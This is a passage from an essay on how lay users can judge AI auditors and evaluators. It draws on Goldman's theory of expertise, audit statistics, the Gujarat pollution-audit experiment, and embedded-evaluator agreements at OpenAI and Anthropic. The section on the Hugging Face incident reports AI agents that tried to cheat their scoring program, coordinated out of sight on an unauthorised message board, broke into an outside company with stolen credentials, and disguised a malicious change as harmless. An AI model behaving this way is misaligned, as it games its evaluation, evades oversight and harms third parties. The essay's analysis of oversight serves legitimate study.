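The credit union's loan officers cannot check most of what an auditor tells them about the network. To hold process-based trust secondhand, they need good grounds to believe the auditor. Hardwig argued that deferring to an expert can be rational, but he offered little help to a layperson who cannot rank experts who disagree. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, argued that a layperson who lacks the experts' reasons for their conclusions may still have reasons to think one expert's reasons are better than another's. He lists five kinds of evidence she might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge experts, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

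Goldman also argues that an expert must know a substantial body of truths about a subject and be able to use them to answer new questions. Knowing slightly more than everyone else isn't enough if everyone else is badly mistaken. Interpretability researchers know more than anyone about what happens inside large networks, but Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Someone could therefore be the leading authority on a network and still not be an expert on why it turned down the baker.

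Goldman allows a weaker sense of "expert" that covers someone who knows a field's evidence and debates but may be wrong about its main questions. Many interpretability researchers clearly meet this standard, so a user may have better reason to believe them about where their methods fail than about how a particular network works.

### Arguments

Experts' arguments contain many statements whose truth a novice can't check. Goldman calls these statements esoteric, and the ones she can check exoteric. Cleo can check whether the network turned down the baker, but not whether a feature represents employment at the mill. She also can't judge how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion. But she may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other never does. Goldman thinks she can reasonably treat this as an inconclusive sign that the first expert knows more.

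A reader can get some evidence of this kind by following the public dispute over whether interpretability will become reliable. But that dispute is about the whole field, and a loan officer wants to know about one network. She will usually have a single report and no opposing expert's view to compare it with. Critics have responded to some audits and safety cases for leading models, as Mowshowitz did when he rejected Anthropic's conclusion about its research speed. They are unlikely to examine a small lender's network.

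Goldman warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. A polished presentation is even weaker evidence of expertise now that language models can write audit reports. In Yoo's experiment, a model wrote many reports that were correct but cited internal evidence from the wrong passage.

### Agreement

A claim doesn't always become more credible when more experts accept it. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A stranger who asks a hundred followers learns no more than if she had asked only the guru. What a second expert's agreement adds depends on this ratio:

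P(second agrees | first agrees, claim true) / P(second agrees | first agrees, claim false)

Suppose one auditor tells Cleo that the network favours mill workers, and she thinks the claim is as likely to be true as false. If a second auditor would agree 90 per cent of the time when the claim is true and 10 per cent when it is false, the ratio of these two rates is 9, and his agreement raises the probability from 50 to 90 per cent. If he would agree 90 per cent of the time either way, the ratio is 1, and his agreement leaves the probability at 50 per cent, even if he is as reliable as the first auditor.

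A second expert's agreement can add weight to the first expert's conclusion even if he has read her reasons, as long as he looked for flaws she might have missed and would have objected had he found any.

Interpretability researchers can easily fail to be independent of one another. Two teams that use the same sparse autoencoder will miss the same concepts, and if one language model labelled the autoencoder's features, both teams will share its labelling mistakes. Researchers who learned the same methods may all omit the same control, such as a comparison with a random network. Colleagues at one company may depend on it for data, computing power and salaries, which gives them all the same reasons not to look further.

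Agreement is more useful when the analysts worked in different ways. If all of Mahale's search settings had led to the same account of GPT-2 small, shared assumptions would have been a less likely explanation for the agreement. Cleo could perhaps find out whether two auditors have the same employer or rely on the same developer's figures, but she would struggle to tell whether they would have made the same mistake.

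### Credentials

Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement. A certifying body grants them to people who have mastered the methods and facts it considers fundamental, so a credential can be no more reliable than the body's knowledge. Goldman cites Robyn Dawes, who found the expertise of mental health professionals scientifically doubtful despite their many credentials.

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, called for standards for AI assessments, followed by a formal process for accrediting assessors. Accreditation could show that an auditor keeps good records, protects confidential data and follows agreed methods. Accrediting someone to explain networks would be harder, because researchers have no accepted measure of whether an explanation is faithful.

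For now, a user can look for outsiders' appraisals of particular work. For example, reviewers spent four person-months assessing DeepMind's safety case, and Dehaene and Naccache questioned Anthropic's researcher about the global workspace. Neither appraisal would help the credit union judge its own auditor.

### Interests

A layperson can often discover an expert's interests more easily than anything else about the expert. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 per cent of reports funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. This gap gives a reader a reason to treat the two groups of reports differently. It doesn't prove that the companies' researchers distorted their findings, since companies may have paid for studies of drugs that already looked promising.

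Many of the people who know most about a commercial model work for the company that sells it. Few others can inspect the model's internals, so a user who ignored these employees would miss much of what is known about it. She can give more weight to what they say against their own interests. For example, DeepMind's researchers had put work into sparse autoencoders before they reported that a simple probe did better, and Nanda has cautioned against expecting too much from his own field. Outside evaluators also have interests, which depend on who chooses and pays them.

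A bias that a whole field shares is harder to detect. Goldman suggests that researchers competing for funds may habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence, especially to outsiders. If interpretability researchers did this, consulting more of them wouldn't help a user detect it.

### Track records

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. A novice can check some of an expert's past answers to questions she couldn't answer herself, because some of those questions become easy later. His example is the claim that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Most people today could only guess whether it is true, but anyone in Santa Fe will be able to see on the day. Similarly, a car owner who knows nothing about engines can see whether a mechanic's repair worked.

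Cleo can use this method if the credit union lets her enter test applications. When an auditor tells her that the network favours mill workers, she can resubmit the baker's application with the mill as the employer and see whether the score rises. If the form has many fields, a correct prediction is unlikely to be luck. If only 3 of 40 fields affected the score, someone guessing would name one of them 7.5 per cent of the time, and two different ones in two guesses about 0.4 per cent of the time. Cleo can therefore check an expert's claim about which cues matter, whereas Ada has no such test for the approval she receives.

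But the test can't reveal a cue that the auditor never mentioned. It also doesn't show that the auditor has identified the mechanism, because rival explanations may predict the same change in the score. After the next retraining, Cleo would have a record of the auditor's past success but no check on the new version.

A claim that a model has no hidden defect is much harder to check, because a defect may not appear before the developer withdraws the model. Auditing games can provide the missing track record, but, as Kaur pointed out, laboratories almost never publish one, so most users cannot see it.

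### What a pass is worth

Suppose again that one model in ten has a serious hidden defect, and that an audit catches 60 per cent of these. If it also wrongly flags 5 per cent of sound models, the chance of a defect after a pass is:

(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 0.04 / 0.895 ≈ 4.5%

The user may also suspect that the auditor passes everything, whether from laziness or to please the developer. If the chance of this is 30 per cent, a defective model passes with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58, and a sound one with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.965. Other assumptions give these results:

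| Audit | Defective models that pass | Sound models that pass | Chance of a defect after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 60% of defects | 40% | 95% | 4.5% |
| Catches 60%, with a 30% chance that the auditor passes everything | 58% | 96.5% | 6.3% |
| Catches 20% of defects | 80% | 95% | 8.6% |
| Catches 20%, with a 30% chance that the auditor passes everything | 86% | 96.5% | 9.0% |

In this example, an honest auditor with weak methods leaves the user worse off than a skilled auditor she only partly trusts. The lower rate is realistic for some faults, since it is close to the average on the hardest models in *AuditBench*. The user therefore needs to know how often an auditor's methods work, as well as whether the auditor is independent.

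With the 60 per cent audit, a flagged model has a 57 per cent chance of being defective. Unlike the figure for a passed model, this doesn't fall if the auditor might pass everything, because such an auditor would never flag a model. A user can also learn from how often the auditor flags models. An honest auditor using this audit would pass 89.5 per cent of models, so she would pass 20 in a row about 11 per cent of the time. After 20 passes in a row, the chance that an auditor passes everything rises from 30 to about 80 per cent. A layperson could do this calculation if auditors published how many models they flagged as well as how many they passed.

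A second audit helps only if it can catch defects the first one missed. If the two audits make independent mistakes, passing both lowers the chance of a defect from 4.5 to 1.9 per cent. If the second uses the same methods and passes every model the first one passed, the chance stays at 4.5 per cent. These figures only illustrate how the chances depend on one another, because nobody has measured how many models have serious hidden defects.

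### Auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists measured how often auditors gave false passes. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had been required to submit a yearly environmental audit from an auditor they chose and paid themselves. An auditor could lose her certificate for a false report, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, so auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

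Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system. They took 473 plants in two industrial regions and randomly put about half under new rules for two years. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the researchers based pay on accuracy, giving the more accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

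Under the old system, auditors' reports on some pollutants were mostly false. For particles in smoke, auditors in the control group reported 93 per cent of plants as within the legal limit, and placed 73 per cent just below it, between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit. When the colleges took their own readings at these plants, 59 per cent were over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as legal.

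Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report an illegal reading as legal. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the difference didn't arise only because more honest firms had joined the experiment. But false reporting continued. Auditors under the new rules still placed 39 per cent of smoke readings just below the limit, where 14 per cent of the colleges' readings fell.

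The plants also polluted less, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average. The reduction came mainly from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once and couldn't separate their effects. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but they didn't assign it at random. They also warn that the effects might weaken over time if the colleges began to collude with auditors. Gujarat adopted random assignment statewide in 2015, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the economists' research network.

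The lesson about incentives probably also applies to AI, since an evaluator who needs a developer's next contract has the same reason to be lenient. Koivula and Tlaie propose a similar remedy, a common fund that would choose and pay assessors. Random assignment might work less well, because an evaluator needs time to learn a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues make a similar point about financial auditors and suggest that longer assignments may suit complex work.

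The repeat visits are harder to copy for AI. The colleges could find out how much a plant was really polluting by using the same instruments as the auditors, but a second evaluator of a model may be no better than the first at finding a hidden defect. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative from Rahman (2012), which is to change something at random and see whether the monitor reports it. For AI, this would mean mixing models with planted faults in with real ones, without telling the auditors which were which. The auditors' pay could then depend on finding the faults, and users could consult their track record. But auditors might become good at finding planted faults and remain poor at finding natural ones.

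### A certificate for breast implants

An honest, competent auditor can still give users false confidence if they misunderstand what she examined. Koivula and Tlaie recommend Germany's TÜV inspection bodies as a model for assessing AI. One of them, TÜV Rheinland, audited the quality system of the French manufacturer PIP, which made breast implants from industrial silicone. PIP itself had appointed TÜV Rheinland, as European certification rules allowed.

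The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) concerned a German woman who received PIP implants in 2008. She had them removed after the French authorities discovered the silicone in 2010. PIP was insolvent by then, so she sought €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland. She argued that its inspectors would have discovered the fraud if they had looked at PIP's invoices and delivery notes.

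The Court held that a certifying body had no general duty under the directive then in force to make unannounced visits, examine the devices or read the manufacturer's business records. It had to take all necessary steps only if there was evidence that a device might not comply. The Court also held that certification was meant to protect patients, but that national law determined when a certifying body was liable to them. National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reports that a French court found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, while the German courts that had heard such cases by then had not.

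A patient could easily have assumed that somebody had tested a certified implant. Users of AI could make the same mistake if an auditor certifies only that a developer followed its own procedures. A developer can also swap an approved network for another version more easily than PIP could swap its silicone.

The comparison is weaker for faults the developer doesn't know about. If Schmitt was right, PIP's invoices could have exposed the silicone, because the company had bought it. A network's hidden tendency may not appear in any company record, although the training data did reveal the planted motive in Anthropic's 2025 auditing game. The developer's records can therefore help an auditor, but a loan officer should also ask whether anyone tested the version that scored the baker.

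## The terms on which outside evaluators work

An outside evaluator can test the version of a model that people use only with the developer's permission. For the most capable models, developers and evaluators settle this in agreements, and they have begun to publish the main terms. These terms affect how much an evaluator can learn and how much of that she can tell users.

Access includes the models, documents and employees evaluators can reach, the time they have, and whether they can run their own experiments. Independence means they choose their questions and reach their conclusions without relying on the developer for money or future work. Freedom to publish means they can release their findings without the developer's permission. Developers usually limit this freedom by keeping a right to redact some information. Evaluators may secure the right to tell readers about the limits on their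 work, which the evaluation group Apollo Research calls "meta-transparency".

An evaluator with excellent access can still be of little use to the public if the developer controls what she publishes. Suppose the developer of the credit union's network lets her examine everything, and she discovers that the network favours mill workers. If the developer removes that cue from her report as a trade secret, she can publish only that the network treats some applicants badly. Cleo could have used the cue, but like Ada she gets a verdict without reasons.

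Letting evaluators say that a developer removed something from their report helps readers even when the removed material stays secret. Suppose evaluators examine 100 models and find a serious fault in 10, and developers remove half of these findings from the reports. Readers see 95 reports that mention no serious fault, but 5 of those, about 5 per cent, are on faulty models. Suppose developers also remove harmless secrets from 30 of the 90 reports on sound models. If evaluators can say which reports had material removed, readers can trust that the 60 reports with no removals leave out no fault, and can question the other 35, of which 5, or 14 per cent, are on faulty models.

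### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks, and they were trying to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could cheat it. OpenAI invited three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack.

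The researchers could study the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice, for six days in all, after they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data. In *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, a New York Times story in The Indian Express, Cotra says that the team's view of the incident changed in big ways over the six days. They did not learn how the agents had organised themselves until the last day.

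OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions and to events up to 13 July. It excluded earlier incidents during training and the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told the New York Times that the compromise was probably more important for judging the incident's severity. The investigators also could not run the internal model most involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could read what the model had written, but they couldn't change its circumstances to see whether it would have behaved differently.

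The investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts and not enough time to read them, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. They relied mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk told the New York Times that the model's main weakness was credulity. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a description that made it look harmless. The analysis agent's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second agent's analysis suggested that the first might even have overstated the problem, since other agents on the message board had approved the change. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the investigators noticed no lies in GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis but weren't confident they would have detected them.

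OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed no more than thirty direct quotations from the models' chains of thought, so Wijk and colleagues paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. They wrote that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing else that was important to their conclusions. They also edited the report's emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI. They knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and said this had influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their findings.

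### Employee-like access at Anthropic

In September, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outside examiners who work inside an AI company with access to its internal systems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had started to give a METR team "employee-like access".

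According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. METR can publish without prior approval, but Anthropic can remove limited kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, adds that METR can explain what kind of material Anthropic removed and say whether it agrees. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks.

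METR is the only evaluator with these terms. Anthropic sorts outside evaluators into three tiers. Those in the lowest, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, conduct narrow reviews and need the company's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. A reader who sees that outsiders evaluated an Anthropic model therefore also needs to know their tier.

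Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent examiners in the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic, because bank examiners work in whole teams and follow procedures established over decades. He says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a leading AI company and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security calls the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people have been asking for. Both men may be right, because six people with wide access can follow a suspicion wherever it leads but can't look everywhere. If their report mentions no problem in some part of the company, they may not have had time to look there.

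### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo will examine four claims about models subverting OpenAI's control over them: that training does not encourage subversion, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will assess OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

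The terms differ a good deal from Anthropic's, and from one evaluator to the next:

| Evaluators | Team and time | What they can see | What the developer can remove | What they can say about the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research, on the Hugging Face attack | Three people for six days | Agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, in OpenAI's offices | Any non-public information | The scope and main terms, and whether removals mattered |
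| METR at Anthropic | Six people, from October 2026 | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams can see | Customer data, privileged material, some details of model architecture | What kind of material Anthropic removed, and whether METR agrees |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data, test results and records of flagged behaviour | Confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | How removals affect the conclusions |
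| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, from early December 2026 | A handful of models, selected tests, many past transcripts | Non-public information, and every result about internal-only models | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and the effect |

Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access isn't comparable to "employee-like" access. It will give its complete findings, including its non-public findings about internal-only models, to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

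METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. It can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. METR had wanted a broad survey of misaligned behaviour and, according to Mowshowitz, had also asked to analyse internal incidents. A second METR assessment would cover OpenAI's monitoring, but it depends on further agreement about its scope.

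Goodfire's agreement is the one that centres on interpretability. Its researchers will work inside OpenAI and analyse models' internal activity during training to monitor training runs and correct undesired behaviour. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the "primary audience" for this work is OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work.

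Users may benefit if Goodfire finds and helps correct faults before a model's release. Of the four evaluators, Goodfire has the task most likely to produce process knowledge, but that knowledge will go first to the people who already know the models best. Users could hold process-based trust secondhand only if they learned which internal patterns Goodfire found and what those patterns predict. OpenAI has little commercial reason to publish these findings about a model that rivals would like to copy.

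### Who chooses and who pays

OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's embedded team, and can screen them for security risks, confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest. It also decides on requests for more access. Transluce can appeal disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee. Screening people who will see trade secrets is ordinary practice, but a veto could also keep out a persistent critic, and readers would find it hard to tell why someone was rejected. Under Anthropic's published criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

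The organisations have partly avoided the problem that corrupted Gujarat's environmental audits, where plants paid their own auditors. METR says in *Featured Research* that it accepts no compensation for its evaluations, although companies provide access and free use of their models. In August 2026, it reported that donors had committed about $71 million in six months, so it doesn't need a developer's fee to survive. Transluce is also working without payment, though OpenAI is covering the cost of computing. Goodfire's position is more complicated because, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz describes, OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned the idea down.

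Free computing is still a benefit, and the Hugging Face investigators estimated that they had used about $400,000 worth. Evaluators depend more seriously on being invited back, since even those who work for nothing can't examine a model without the developer's consent. The remark by Wijk and colleagues about discouraging companies shows that this dependence can influence what evaluators write even if nobody at the company asks for anything.

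METR has shown it will contradict a developer. In a review published in May 2026, it concluded that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its claim that catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR wider access than it gave any other evaluator. This is better evidence of independence than a policy on fees, though one case can't show how every company would respond.

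### Why companies limit access, and why critics object

Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can also leak secrets unintentionally. In two security incidents at METR this year, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's public infrastructure. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but the incidents give developers a reason to keep evaluators on company premises and machines.

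OpenAI told NPR that another reason for starting small is that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. No standards are settled, but evaluators have proposed some. Transluce will describe its working conditions according to AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. In October, METR wrote that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, finds that the November agreements fall far short of METR's recommendation.

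Critics object most to the restrictions on talking to employees. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says in an NPR story, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026), that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees at all, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can say that OpenAI declined to confirm something. OpenAI replies that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees.

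Requiring confirmation has a reasonable purpose, since an employee may be mistaken or may pass on a rumour. But requiring evaluators to report a conversation before it happens could prevent them from hearing the rumour at all. *AuditBench* suggested that the hard part is often thinking of the right hypothesis, and an employee who has watched a model misbehave can supply one in a sentence. Evaluators could then look for their own evidence and request documents about a problem they might not otherwise have known existed.

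OpenAI had also recently dismissed three safety researchers for what it says were breaches of its information policy in connection with an outside safety collaboration. One, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the two organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack. In response to the November agreements, he wrote that Altman's promise of employee-like access had been "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to retract quietly. Another, Mikita Balesni, recalled that in the week he left, outside auditors were negotiating with OpenAI for small improvements in access, although Altman had already promised far more.

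The dismissed employees have a reason to judge the company harshly, but the published terms support their main point, since Transluce also says it lacks employee-like access. Even if the dismissals were justified, other employees may now be more reluctant to talk to evaluators, as Mowshowitz points out. He is still glad that OpenAI signed the agreements voluntarily, and he considers all four evaluators good choices. His larger complaint is that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

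Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, rejects secrecy as a reason to deny outsiders access. She told the New York Times that outsiders gain access to nuclear and aviation systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property, so AI companies could provide access too. Her comparison shows that companies can protect their secrets and still allow inspections if inspectors keep what they learn confidential. It doesn't settle how much inspectors should publish, which matters more to a user who wants reasons to believe them.

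### A report without most of its evidence

For its November report on Anthropic, METR saw a great deal of company information but could publish little of it. METR spent about eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October, studying how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal estimates of progress and interviews with researchers. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR found that Anthropic had made about as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before October 2025. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the estimate as roughly double the earlier pace, with a plausible range from about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the increase.

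METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement about redactions. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

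A reader can check some of the argument. The headline figure follows from the benchmark comparison, since two years' progress in one year is a doubling. She can also look at publicly available models, but Mowshowitz notes that their scores alone are consistent with no general speedup. The acceleration is much clearer in the scores of internal models, which she can't test.

The cause of the increase is harder to check, because a single figure for the pace is compatible with several explanations. Suppose that help from AI multiplied the pace by 1.6 and extra computing power multiplied it by 1.25:

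1.6 × 1.25 = 2

If computing power had contributed a factor of 1.6 and AI only 1.25, the pace would still have doubled. The split matters for the future because better models could speed up the work on their successors, while extra computing power depends on how many chips the company can buy. METR's researchers saw internal evidence on this question, but readers have only METR's judgement and part of that evidence. Anthropic also removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which would have helped readers judge whether the acceleration could continue.

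Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removals. In a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he accepts that they make METR's work harder to check. He argues that revealing exactly what drives the speedup would harm the company commercially and could also show competitors how to go faster, increasing the risk that worried METR. This is a better reason than embarrassment, and the company did let METR publish an alarming conclusion, but readers who accept the reason still don't have the evidence that was removed.

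McCandlish also says that many of METR's conclusions match his own. His agreement adds some evidence because he knows the company's research from the inside, but he and METR looked at much of the same data. It is also unclear which conclusions would serve his interests, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and fast progress may attract investors but also worry regulators.

Much of what Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, and METR's staff disagreed about some of it. METR says the public therefore has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal, given what is at stake. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, on uncutnews.ch, reprints the passage in German.

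Readers of METR's report are better off than Ada, who heard only that experts approved, because METR states its uncertainty and identifies which conclusions rest on evidence they can't see. Unlike Cleo, though, they can't work out what would follow in a case the experts didn't discuss, such as a sudden shortage of chips. McCandlish says the work for this report began before the embedded arrangement and is separate from it. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the November report, whereas the October terms limit removals to narrower categories. METR's first report under those terms will show how much more evidence readers get to see.

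### What the law requires

In the United States, these arrangements depend mainly on promises. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the accord, and Anthropic cites the accord in announcing much wider access for METR. A user therefore can't infer from a company's signature how much its evaluators can see.

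California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers of the most capable models to publish their safety frameworks, say how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, and report critical safety incidents to the state. It doesn't require them to hire an outside evaluator. Newsom vetoed a 2024 bill that would have required yearly independent audits. The 2025 law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company, but it doesn't list private evaluators such as METR among those recipients.

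California has also sued OpenAI. ITPro reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents it would not have shown an evaluator, but this happens after the harm, and the court may keep some of the documents confidential.

Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk must evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also evaluate such a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the model, including its source code. These experts don't need the developer's invitation, so they have less reason to worry about whether it will invite them again. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, as Anthropic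 and OpenAI have, also commit to using independent external evaluators in many cases. The Act doesn't entitle ordinary users to read what these experts find, and the Commission must protect trade secrets.

Members of both parties in the US Congress have proposed the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, which would create a framework for independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, told the New York Times after the Hugging Face attack that he couldn't be sure it was unprecedented, because companies report such incidents voluntarily. METR's team works at Anthropic because the company agreed to it, whereas bank examiners, whom Anthropic took as its model, have a legal right to enter a bank and read its records.

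## How people respond to expert assurance

Even when an evaluator can publish everything she finds, the user must still receive information specific enough to guide her reliance. This is the last premise in the argument for secondhand process-based trust. It depends on psychology as well as on the message, because people may respond to an assurance in ways that its content does not justify.

If the credit union's loan officers learn that auditors have examined the network, they might feel that they understand it better, trust it more, or get better at telling which scores to accept. Only the last of these is calibration, because an officer who trusts the network more may just accept more scores, including some that are wrong. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), a study of people who use AI to detect lies, notes that computing researchers usually treat overreliance as too much trust,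 without comparing people's reliance with the best use they could have made of the system.

### Feeling that one understands

Sloman and Rabb (2016), in *Your Understanding Is My Understanding*, tested whether people mistake other people's knowledge for their own. They invented natural phenomena, such as a glowing rock and a weather system that rains helium, and described them without explaining them. Some participants read that scientists understood the phenomenon, and others that they did not yet understand it. Everyone then rated their own understanding from 1 to 7.

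Brown University's *Believing that others understand helps us feel that we do* (2016) reports that, in a first experiment with 69 people, ratings of their own understanding averaged 2.42 when scientists understood the phenomenon and 1.79 when they didn't. A third experiment, with 244 people, found the same effect whether participants read that the phenomenon was easy or hard to understand, so they were probably not just rating how understandable it sounded. In the fourth, with 257 people, the researchers shortened the descriptions and reminded readers that a description is not an explanation. The averages were then 2.10 and 1.90. All these ratings are near the bottom of the scale, so few people thought they understood the phenomenon, but those who read that scientists did rated their own understanding slightly higher than they should have.

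The second experiment is the most relevant to AI companies that keep secrets. Some of its 106 participants read that scientists understood the phenomenon but could not share their knowledge because it was a government secret. Ratings averaged 1.93 when the knowledge was available, 1.77 when it was secret and 1.63 when scientists had none. Sloman and Rabb concluded that the effect occurs only when people seem to have access to the explanation. But the average for secret knowledge is about halfway between the other two, and a study of this size could easily have missed a small effect.

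If they are right, a company that publishes a long technical report may give its customers more of this false sense of understanding than one that keeps its findings secret, even if no customer reads the report.

Later experiments have mostly supported the basic finding. *How others drive our sense of understanding of policies* (Rabb, Han and Sloman, 2020) reports the same effect in five experiments on political issues, with 1,767 people in all. The effect persisted when the researchers changed the experiments to try to eliminate it, and it did not depend on people's politics. People's attitudes to the policies varied with their ideology and their sense of understanding, but not with how much they actually knew.

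Fullerton, Sloman and Chan (2020), in *Evidence for a Community of Knowledge Across Culture*, repeated the test with Chinese students and added a condition that said nothing about whether experts understood. Among the 213 students whose answers they analysed, ratings averaged 2.88 when the text said experts understood, 2.78 when it said nothing, and 2.60 when it said they didn't. The condition accounted for about 3 to 4 per cent of the variation in ratings, after allowing for other factors. For the three scientific phenomena taken from the 2016 study, the result fell just short of statistical significance. The students answered much faster than the researchers had expected, which suggests that some weren't paying much attention.

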